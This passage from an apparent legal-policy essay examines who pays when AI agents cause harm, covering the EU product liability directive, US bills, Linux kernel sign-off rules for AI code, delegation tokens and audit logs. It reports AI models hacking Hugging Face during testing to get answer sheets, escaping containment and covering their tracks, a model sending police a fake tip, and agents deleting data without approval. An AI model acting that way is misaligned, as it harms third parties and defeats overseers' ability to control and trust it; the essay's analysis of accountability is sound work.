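California leaves the victim to find a claim under existing law, whereas the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) provides one. Member states must bring their national laws into line with it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification can make an old product legally new. For AI systems, this could happen through a software update or continuous learning.

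The victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, so these rules would cover the office agent that was not subject to strict liability in England.

| Party | Position under the Directive |
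|---|---|
| System provider | Manufacturer of the product |
| Developer of the model | Manufacturer of a component, liable if the component is defective and makes the product defective |
| Deployer | Not liable, unless it developed the agent itself, put its own name on it as if it were the maker, or substantially modified it and then put it into service |
| Credential holder and contributors | Not liable |
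| Volunteers who publish open-source software non-commercially | Not liable, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is |

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This matters for AI agents because many of the companies that build them are American or Chinese.

A deployer that only changes settings will usually remain outside the Directive. Under the Directive's default definition, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A firm that turns off confirmation gates increases the danger, but a manufacturer that offers the switch has presumably foreseen its use.

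According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and contracts cannot limit liability towards the victim. So the clause in company Y's terms about agents sometimes doing unexpected things would give it little protection against a claim by an injured European consumer.

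Manufacturers have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict it. This defence would be hard to use for agents that ignore instructions, because researchers have repeatedly documented that problem. A component maker can also avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of the company that built it. For example, if a system provider gave a model unlimited deletion rights and no approval step, the model's developer could argue that the product's design was at fault.

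Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, but national law determines their shares when one claims contribution from another. Under the Directive's one exception, a large company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree with that firm in advance not to claim its money back.

### Evidence the victim doesn't have

IMDA's group worried that victims often can't prove what happened inside an AI system. The Directive addresses this problem in two steps. First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to explain complicated material in an understandable form.

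Second, courts must presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them. They presume a defect if

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose,
- the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A product that lacks legally required logging falls under the second of these. Courts also presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

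Another presumption seems designed for AI. If the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, for instance because of technical complexity, they need only show that the defect or the link is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

These rules would have helped the owner of a private mailbox that an agent like Ash wiped, if the agent had been a commercial product. They help much less with deciding which of two contributors was more careless, because that question arises only after the victim has been paid, and national law governs it.

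### When another person's carelessness contributed

The Directive contains a rule that fits blended input. Suppose Nina and her brother Tom share a household agent, and Nina has connected her online photo storage to it. Tom asks the agent to free up some space, and it deletes her photographs without asking. Nina pays a recovery firm €3,000. A court finds the agent defective and thinks Tom's careless request deserves 40 percent of the blame.

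Nina can still recover the whole €3,000 from the manufacturer, because a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. National law determines whether the manufacturer can then claim €1,200 from Tom. If Nina was careless herself, for example by ignoring a request to install a safety update, and the court put 20 percent of the fault on her, it could reduce her award to €2,400. It could do the same if the careless person was someone she was responsible for, such as a young child.

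This is a sensible way to treat contributors. Nina doesn't have to sue her brother, and the risk that Tom can't pay falls on the manufacturer, which could have built in a confirmation step.

### The losses the Directive leaves out

The photographs are a favourable example, however. Only human beings can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm,
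- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes,
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The rule for data is narrower than the rule for property. A laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work is covered, but a file used for both is not. Victims also normally can't claim compensation for losing data that they can restore from a free backup.

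According to the Directive's preamble, pure economic loss and privacy violations cannot trigger liability on their own, which excludes nearly every loss in the cases so far. The architecture client overpaid for a clinic, Heyneman paid for a conference and PocketOS lost business data. Shambaugh complained of harm to his reputation, and the strangers in Singapore's test case lost money after a leak. These victims would have to rely on contract, negligence, data protection law or another national rule, all of which the Directive leaves intact.

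### Providers, deployers and a withdrawn proposal

The EU's AI Act regulates the same companies but gives their roles different names. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The term covers both the developer of a model and the company that builds an agent on it. A *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

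Under the EU AI Act, a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on one already on the market, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that sets a general office agent to rank job applicants takes on a provider's duties. The original provider then no longer counts as the system's provider, though it generally has to cooperate and supply information.

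The AI Act imposes duties and fines but contains no formula for dividing a victim's loss. It can still affect a lawsuit, because the Directive's presumption of a defect may apply if a high-risk system lacks the automatic logging that the Act requires. Tidying a customer database is not normally a high-risk use, so this will seldom help people harmed by office agents.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The product rules don't help someone suing a careless deployer for financial loss, but this proposal might have. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based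 claims still depend on the law of each member state.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The American debate became urgent after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had hacked another company while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Semafor, the models attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, to get the test's answer sheets. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that they had broken out of a controlled environment and acted without human direction. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200 and adds that they tried to cover their tracks.

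Responsibility is unusually easy to divide here because OpenAI trained the models, set up the test and ran it, making it developer, system provider and deployer at once. No customer had asked for anything and no outsider had lent a password, so if anyone owes Hugging Face compensation, it is OpenAI.

Yet the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law and the one Amazon used against Perplexity, may not apply, because it requires intentional access. OpenAI intended its agents to practise hacking, but nothing suggests that it intended them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents themselves cannot be guilty, because they are not legal persons. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that legislators wrote the intent requirement for human perpetrators, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

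Hugging Face could still seek a remedy despite this gap in hacking law. Negligence requires no intent, and Ohm named state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices as possible routes to accountability. For a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had not contained its agents carefully enough. Foreseeability should be easy to show, because a company that tests how well its agents can break into computers has reason to expect that they might do so.

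Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, worries more broadly that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In criminal law this can happen whenever nobody intended the act. In civil law it also requires that everyone involved was reasonably careful or owed the victim no duty. IMDA's group considered that situation possible in Alice's case. Hugging Face's case may not be an example, since it is far from obvious that OpenAI's precautions were good enough.

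### The case for relying on existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation.

One reasonable argument for this is that a company that expects to pay for damage has a motive to prevent it and usually knows more about its product than a regulator does. Courts can also adapt. Ohm wants new legislation, but he praised the common law for applying "time-tested liability principles" to new situations. Many Republicans add that regulation could slow American companies while China catches up.

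The administration has added its own pressure to the threat of lawsuits. In September, company executives signed safety commitments at the White House, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding". In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm.

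But Bessent's sentence does not describe existing law, under which creators are usually liable for what they build and generate only if a claimant proves carelessness. Stanciuc also notes that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be to blame. Anyone who takes Bessent's principle literally should support strict liability for developers, which would require new legislation or a considerable change in the case law. Ohm asked Congress for such legislation.

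### Four proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | Treatment of users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Lack of reasonable care, failure to warn, broken warranty or strict liability | They count as deployers, who are treated as developers if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse the system | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and sent to committee |
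| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, for hacking | No reasonable safeguards (developers); recklessness (operators) | Liable as operators | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability despite reasonable care | Not its target | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Sets duties for agents, with liability for their mistakes an open question | Loyalty to the user | Protected as the people whom agents serve | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 |

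The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a developer could be liable on four grounds: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. For defective design, the claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible.

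The bill defines developers and deployers unusually broadly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the product, which would include most system providers. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates it, even for personal purposes, so Natalie, who told Ash to reset a mailbox, would be a deployer. She would be treated as a developer only if she had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The committee gives no other grounds that would cover a user who merely words a request carelessly.

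Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act to close the gap in hacking law. As 葉 describes it, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. Hawley had earlier described the plan as covering reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users. But "should have known" is close to ordinary negligence, while recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk.

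This bill would fit the Hugging Face break-in well. OpenAI knew that its agents might be able to hack, so the dispute would be about its safeguards. The bill would help most victims in a shared channel much less, because the typical accident there is a careless deletion or disclosure made with a valid login.

The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct), drafted by Representative Lori Trahan, goes furthest. It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. This would address Weil's worry, since a victim would no longer need to find someone who was careless. It would also concentrate liability on the party that often knows least about the users and their data. Whether that is fair depends on whether the developer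 could recover part of the money from a deployer, such as one that had switched off every safeguard.

The AI AGENT Act, by contrast, would let agents access a range of online platforms on a user's behalf, according to a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The agents would owe that user a duty of loyalty and face limits on what they may do with the user's data. This right of access could weaken objections like Amazon's to Perplexity's shopping agent.

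The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists several open questions about who would be liable if an agent followed an ambiguous instruction, exceeded its authority or was misled by a manipulated text. Its example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. A duty of loyalty doesn't settle who is liable in such cases, and it helps even less when an agent has several users, because loyalty to Marco could mean deleting records that Priya needs.

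Barnes & Thornburg also describe a broader Senate proposal that addresses more directly how a victim would collect damages. A developer and a deployer that both contributed to a harm would be jointly and severally liable, but the companies would still have to work out their final shares between themselves. The proposal would also cover financial and reputational harm, which the EU's Directive leaves out.

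Two other bills are meant to prevent incidents rather than compensate companies like Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or restrict dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports on the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish standards for securing agents. Cheong and colleagues found that judges had nothing to compare a deployer's precautions with, and published standards could fill that gap.

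### The deleted customer record under both laws

Suppose that the shared-channel deletion, in which the agent misread Marco's request and cost one of the wholesaler's customers $120,000, happens in California.

Under AB 316, the delivery firm, the companies that built the agent and Marco, who used it, could not argue that the agent chose by itself to treat old records as stale. But the delivery firm could try to prove that Marco would have approved the deletion anyway, so a confirmation gate would have changed nothing. Marco could say that he had no reason to expect the agent to apply his word to active customers. Each could also blame the others, including Lena for saying that the agent needn't check.

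AB 316 doesn't address the customer's bigger problem, which is that its loss is purely financial. Californian courts often refuse to recognise a duty of care in such cases. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a large gas leak nearby. The customer may do better with a contract claim against the wholesaler, if the wholesaler had promised regular deliveries. The wholesaler could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. If the claim succeeded, the wholesaler would have to recover what it could from the delivery firm and the marketing company.

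If the customer won in negligence against several parties, California's general rules would make them jointly liable for economic losses, so even Lena could have to pay the whole sum first. AB 316 would not set any party's percentage of fault.

If the same events happened in Germany with an agent that came on the market in 2027, no one in the original example would have a claim under the Directive. A customer that is a company could not claim, and a shopkeeper trading under their own name could not recover lost profit, because it is pure economic loss. The wholesaler could not claim the cost of restoring its database, because it is a company and the data are used for professional purposes.

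The outcome would be reversed if the customer were a patient who received medical supplies at home and became seriously ill when they stopped coming. Personal injury is covered, so the patient could claim from the system provider, and also from the developer if a defect in the model had made the agent defective. The patient could demand the agent's records and, if the cause remained too technical to prove, would only have to show that a defect was likely. The system provider would answer that the delivery firm had turned off the confirmation gates. The patient could reply that people predictably turn them off, and that a safe agent would still have detected the standing orders.

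If the court agreed with the patient, it would not reduce the award because of Marco's ambiguous word, Lena's remark or the delivery firm's setting. The delivery firm would be liable under the Directive only if it had built the agent, sold it under its own name or substantially modified it. Otherwise, the system provider would have to pay the award first and then ask a German court to decide what the firm, Marco and Lena owed it.

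## Recording who contributed what: Linux sign-offs, delegation tokens and audit logs

A German court that had to divide the patient's award between the delivery firm, Marco and Lena would need to know what each had done. Programmers have long kept such records, because hundreds of people may work on one program. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, use a simple method.

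### Signing for a change to Linux

Anyone who submits a *patch* (a change to the code) to the Linux kernel ends its description with "Signed-off-by" and their name. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, introduced the rule in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that the kernel contained its code. The signature is therefore mainly about where the code came from. According to *Sign your work*, the signer certifies that they wrote the patch or have the right to pass it on as open-source software.

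The full promise is called the Developer's Certificate of Origin. The signer certifies that they wrote the code, adapted code whose licence allows this, or received the patch unchanged from someone who had already certified it. They also agree that the project may keep the record, including their name, public indefinitely.

Because people can sign for patches they received from others, signatures form a chain. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, posted a typical chain in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. Christian Brauner, who wrote the patch, signed first. Three "Reviewed-by" lines name people who checked it. Corbet shortened the description and signed last. If the patch causes trouble, anyone can see who wrote it, who checked it and who passed it on.

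### Only humans may sign

In late 2025 the Linux kernel's maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, as It's FOSS reports in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting rules, in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, forbid AI agents to sign off on patches because only humans can legally certify the Certificate of Origin. Whoever submits AI-written code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it.

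At first, the rules also asked for the tool's name on a separate line. The example in an earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation was "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". In July 2026 Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", for large language model. Jeff Layton wanted to drop the line, arguing that not everyone added it, that it advertised AI companies and that nobody had made clear what the information was for (quoted in Laurent Pinchart's 2026 reply to *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*).

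Other developers disagreed about the line's value. Jori Koolstra (2026) quotes a message from the same discussion in which Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to keep at least a signal that someone had used AI. David Hildenbrand (2026) objected that the line didn't tell him how they had used it. At least one maintainer was already deleting these lines before accepting patches. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the maintainers decided in October to drop the requirement.

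Maintainers still want to know how people make their patches. *Corporate Linux* (2026), from the critical blog LPAR, quotes a report that contributors should explain this in the cover letter, which introduces the patches but doesn't become part of the kernel's change history. LPAR objects that when defects appear, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI wrote the code. An investigator could still search the archived messages, but that takes longer and works only if the contributor disclosed the tool.

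Losing the tool's name is tolerable for the kernel, because a known person takes responsibility for each patch. Someone harmed by an AI agent may need that name more, because to sue a developer they must show which model acted. Shambaugh could not find out which model was behind the agent that attacked him.

A more serious weakness is that people can sign code they don't understand. Pinchart quotes a developer who joked about adding a label for patches whose author has "no clue what any in here does". The Certificate of Origin doesn't prevent this, since a person can have the right to pass on code they don't understand. The AI rules do require a review, and Antipov (2026) writes in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат* that the developer's understanding now matters most. However, a signature doesn't show whether the signer read the code.

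A signature is good evidence of who accepted the job of checking. If that person didn't check, a court has a reason to increase their share of the fault. Even then, a company whose server crashed would have difficulty claiming money from the signer, because the kernel's licence disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows.

### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

Kernel developers can spend weeks on a patch before anyone signs it, but an agent can delete a database in seconds, so software must be able to create and check the record of the agent's authority automatically. Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account with an access token instead of their password.

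RFC 8693, a 2020 standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how a program can exchange one token for another that records a delegation. The new token's *subject* is the person the program acts for, and its *actor* is the program itself. If that program passes the task on, the next token lists the new actor, with the previous actor nested inside the new actor's entry.

In the shared-channel example, the agent used Priya's token to delete a wholesaler's records at Marco's request, after Lena had remarked that it needn't check. Suppose the channel's agent had passed the deletion to a second agent that specialises in cleaning up databases. The main part of the token could look like this:

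```
{
  "sub": "priya@wholesaler.example",
  "scope": "customers:read customers:delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "channel-agent" }
  }
}
```

The token records that the clean-up agent is acting for Priya, may read and delete customer records, and got the task from the channel's agent. The server that issues the token signs it, so nobody can change these entries unnoticed. This improves on Priya's ordinary token because the wholesaler can now tell the agent's deletions from her own.

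However, neither Marco nor Lena appears in the token. The wholesaler could include Marco by adding a field for the person who made the request, since the standard allows extra fields. Lena is harder to include because the token records permission, and her remark didn't give any. The delivery firm's decision to turn off confirmation gates is missing for the same reason.

Under RFC 8693, a system deciding whether to allow an action must ignore everyone in the chain except the subject and the current actor. The nested entries for earlier actors can help an investigator afterwards, but the database can't use them to refuse a task that passed through an agent the wholesaler distrusts.

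*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal by South, Marro and colleagues for "authenticated delegation", in which signed tokens for AI agents carry rules that a computer can check. A rule could, for example, allow the agent to delete only closed accounts, which would have prevented the wholesaler's problem. But Nian and colleagues point out that the proposal covers only the moment of authorisation, so a token could prove what the agent had permission to do but not what it did next.

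### Official work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative treats agent identity as a core priority, according to a 2026 post by Anita Srinivasan on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog. A NIST concept paper considers how companies could adapt existing identity standards to systems with several agents.

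An OAuth extension proposed at the IETF in 2025 would let a user approve a particular agent and would record both the user and the agent in the token. The IETF's OAuth group has also worked on *transaction tokens*, which carry details of the original request from one service to the next. These could preserve Marco's name along the chain, but they would include Lena's remark only if someone had decided beforehand to record such remarks.

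NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, and an IETF draft binds nobody. Anita Srinivasan therefore thinks the main thing missing is a law requiring companies to use the available technology. She proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording the agents' instructions, outputs and developers. Without such an entry, she argues, a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

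### What a log must let an investigator recover

Nian and colleagues set out five questions that an investigator should be able to answer from a log:

1. **What did the agent do?** An entry that an agent "called the database" isn't enough. The investigator needs the command and the result.
2. **In what context?** If an agent sent an email with a person's approval, it matters whether a filter had blocked an earlier version.
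3. **Did the agent follow the rules?** If a rule requires approval and the log has no field for approvals, the investigator can't decide, however many other events the log contains.
4. **Who was responsible?** The log should connect each action to the person who started it.
5. **Can anyone trust the record?** The investigator must be able to detect later changes.

Two measures apply to the fourth question. Each action has a responsibility chain, which runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who originally asked for it. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the log reveals the whole chain:

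attribution completeness = actions with a complete chain ÷ all relevant actions

*Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links that an investigator can recover, counting from the end where the action happened and stopping at the first gap:

attribution chain depth = total links recovered ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose the delivery firm's log covers five actions during Marco's clean-up. It records the handover to the clean-up agent but has no job number linking the handover to what that agent did next.

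| Action | Full chain | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Search for old records | Database tool, channel agent, Marco | 3 of 3 |
| Reread the thread | Chat tool, channel agent, Marco | 3 of 3 |
| Hand the list to the clean-up agent | Channel agent, Marco | 2 of 2 |
| Delete the records | Database tool, clean-up agent, channel agent, Marco | 2 of 4 |
| Post the result in the channel | Chat tool, clean-up agent, channel agent, Marco | 1 of 4 |

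Three of the five chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 60 percent. The investigator recovers 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 11 links, which gives a depth of 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2. With perfect records, the depth would be 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2.

Neither average shows that one of the broken chains is for the deletion, the only action that cost anyone money. A log could have the same score if its broken chains were for two harmless searches instead. So these measures are useful for comparing logging systems, but a court should look at the chain behind the action that did the damage. Here, recording a job number would complete every chain and take almost no effort.

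Even then, the chain would end with Marco and leave out Lena. Nian and colleagues suggest replacing the chain with a network when several parties act jointly. A link from one party to another means the first party's output influenced what the second did. Lena would be linked to the channel's agent if her remark influenced it. They acknowledge, though, that a typical log records what an agent did at each step but not what it relied on, so a court would need other evidence that her remark made a difference.

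### Does good logging exist yet?

Nian and colleagues present three kinds of evidence, all from tools they built themselves. First, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and counted 617 security findings, 269 of which their tool rated critical. They argue that a project with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody tested the projects' logs. The number may also be unreliable. When the same researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

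Their second tool checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes a signed record. It stopped all 48 attacks the researchers had chosen and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. The check typically took 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model may need to respond, so speed is a poor reason not to log. But the tool recorded only who carried out each action and in which session, not the whole chain behind it, and tracing an action back through several agents remains unsolved.

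The third tool is for cases where the log is gone. It hides a statistical pattern in each agent's writing, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed about 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. In a harder test without agent names, its accuracy was only 22 to 24 percent, though other methods reached at most about 4 percent. It can identify agents, but not the people who instructed them, such as Marco or Lena.

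The researchers have not yet fully audited a working system. They also studied only open-source projects, so companies may have better logs that outsiders can't see.

### Accept liability or stop and ask

A log helps to find who is responsible after something has gone wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes rules for agents that pass tasks to one another, possibly across several companies. These rules would settle part of the question of responsibility before anything goes wrong.

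They start from the principle that nobody should escape responsibility by blaming a subcontractor. If agent A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, then B must check C's work and answer to A for it. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims from B under their contract, and B claims from C under theirs. B should also give C only the permissions needed for its part of the task. For instance, the channel's agent could have let the clean-up agent mark old records but not delete them.

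In a long chain, the person at the start can't be expected to check every agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must do one of two things:

- accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, so that the user is in effect insured, or
- stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company.

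An AI agent can't accept liability, so the first option works only if a company promises to pay. In the example, the delivery firm could promise to cover any loss that the clean-up agent caused to the people using the channel. The firm would then have a strong motive to choose that agent carefully and to limit what it could delete.

Such a promise protects the user more than outsiders. The customer that lost $120,000 has a contract with only one company in the chain, the wholesaler, so it normally couldn't enforce the promise. Anita Srinivasan suggests a rule that could fill this gap. When agents from several companies combine without a human choosing them, the law could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise.

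The second option depends on whom the agent asks. Marco would probably have approved the deletion, because he thought "stale" meant closed accounts. The agent Ash also stopped to ask, but it asked Natalie, who had nothing to lose. The request should go to someone with authority over the data, here Priya or a colleague at the wholesaler, and include the list of records the agent plans to delete.

People who get constant requests stop examining them, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest saving interruptions for important or uncertain steps. They also warn against creating a *moral crumple zone*, in which a person has little real control but is there to take the blame. A kernel developer can refuse to sign a patch or take another week to read it. An employee who must approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day can't do the same, so a court should give that employee's approvals much less weight.

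### Privacy, cost and records that favour their keeper

A log detailed enough to trace Lena's remark would also contain her colleagues' remarks and probably customers' personal data. European data protection law bars companies from keeping more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues accept that this conflicts with detailed logging and don't claim to have resolved the conflict. They suggest recording only what the rules require, hiding names and limiting access.

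Tomašev and colleagues also suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, a mathematical technique for proving that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Such a proof might show that the clean-up agent had deleted exactly the records on its list, but it would not show that the loss happened because somebody had put the wrong records there.

Logging also takes effort from people. The kernel's "Assisted-by" line took seconds to write, yet not everyone added it, and Layton thought its purpose was unclear. A company is more likely to get useful records if software writes them automatically and people know what the records are for.

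The hardest problem is that the company most likely to face a claim often keeps the log. Many systems protect logs with *hashes*, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a text. Almost any change to the text produces a different code. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, an investigator can detect a change to an old entry because the later hashes no longer match.

But a company that controls the whole log could alter an entry, recalculate all the later hashes and sign the new version with its own key. An outsider can detect this only with an independent copy of one of the hashes the company replaced. The delivery firm could send the wholesaler the latest hash every hour, which would take little effort and reveal nothing about the conversations. It still would not expose an event that the firm never recorded.

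### When the log is missing

Yao proposes an adverse inference as the remedy for missing agent logs. An English court used this remedy in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. The goldsmith didn't produce the jewel in court, so the judge told the jury to assume it had been of the finest quality.

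In the shared-channel example, if the delivery firm had deleted its log after the customer complained, a court could assume that a confirmation gate would have prevented the loss. The firm would then gain nothing by deleting the log.

But the remedy has limits. In US federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from the other side. If the loss was merely careless, the judge can order milder measures. The remedy also does not apply to a company that never kept a log, because no records were lost. Companies would have a reason to record as little as possible if detailed logs could only hurt them and missing logs rarely did.

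A legal duty to keep logs would remove much of that advantage, because failing to keep them would itself be a breach. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty for high-risk systems and requires their automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. Most office agents fall outside that category. The duty could reasonably be extended to any agent that can delete data, spend money or send messages for several people, with strict limits on who may read the logs and how long the company may keep them.

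When several people contributed to a loss, an adverse inference should count only against whoever was responsible for the missing record. Lena had no control over the delivery firm's log. If the firm has lost the part that would show whether the agent relied on her remark, a court should not let the firm reduce its share of the loss by claiming that the agent did.

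## Calculating shares, including a share for the agent

Even if the delivery firm had kept a perfect log, so that nobody disputed how the agent in its channel came to delete the wholesaler's customer records, a court would still have to divide the customer's $120,000 loss into shares. Computer scientists and economists have formulas for this kind of problem. The formulas work fairly well for measuring how much each person's act mattered to the outcome, but much less well for determining who should pay.

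The deletion needed Priya's token and Marco's request. It also needed the agent to go ahead without asking anyone, and there were two reasons why it did. The delivery firm, as deployer, had turned confirmation gates off by default, and Lena had said that the agent needn't check. Assume that either was enough. With the gates off, the agent would have gone ahead even if Lena had said nothing. With the gates on, it would have taken her remark as the approval it needed. So the loss required

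token **and** request **and** (remark **or** default).

Priya's and Marco's employers would normally pay for their carelessness, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with the people's own names.

### Two causes that were each enough

The records would still exist if either the token or the request had been missing, so Priya and Marco are both causes under the usual "but for" test. Given both, either Lena's remark or the gates being off was enough for the agent to delete the records. Lena and the firm can therefore each avoid responsibility under this test by blaming the other, although the customer would have lost nothing if neither had acted.

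Courts have faced this problem in cases about fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1927), a fire started by a railroad merged with another of about equal size and burned the claimant's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railroad liable for the whole loss and reasoned that it would be liable even if a third person had set the other fire.

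The American Law Institute made this a general rule in section 27 of its restatement on physical and emotional harm. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2022) quotes it: if several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". Lena's remark and the default would both count as causes. Porter and colleagues' definition of a cause gives the same answer, because the remark is a necessary part of one set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm (token, request, remark) and the default is a necessary part of another.

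In 2022 some opponents of the rule were urging the Institute to drop it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) chose the but-for test for most cases and abandoned an older "substantial factor" test as confusing, but it still wants jurors to hear about the two fires when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. Section 27 also covers physical harm, while the customer lost money. A court would have to extend the rule to financial loss, though the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on the type of harm.

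The case is harder if Lena's remark was innocent, perhaps because she reasonably assumed that the agent would show Marco a list first. She would owe nothing, since negligence requires more than causing a loss. But the firm could argue that its own carelessness made no difference, because her remark would have led to the same loss anyway. American courts once disagreed about that argument. The tort scholar Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as siding with *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case that kept a railroad liable even if nobody was to blame for the other fire. That seems right, because Lena's good faith is no reason to excuse the firm. Sebok also notes in *Damages* that section 27 leaves open how to divide the damages between two wrongdoers. A later restatement, on remedies, makes both liable for all or part of the damages.

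### Grading causes by how close they came to being decisive

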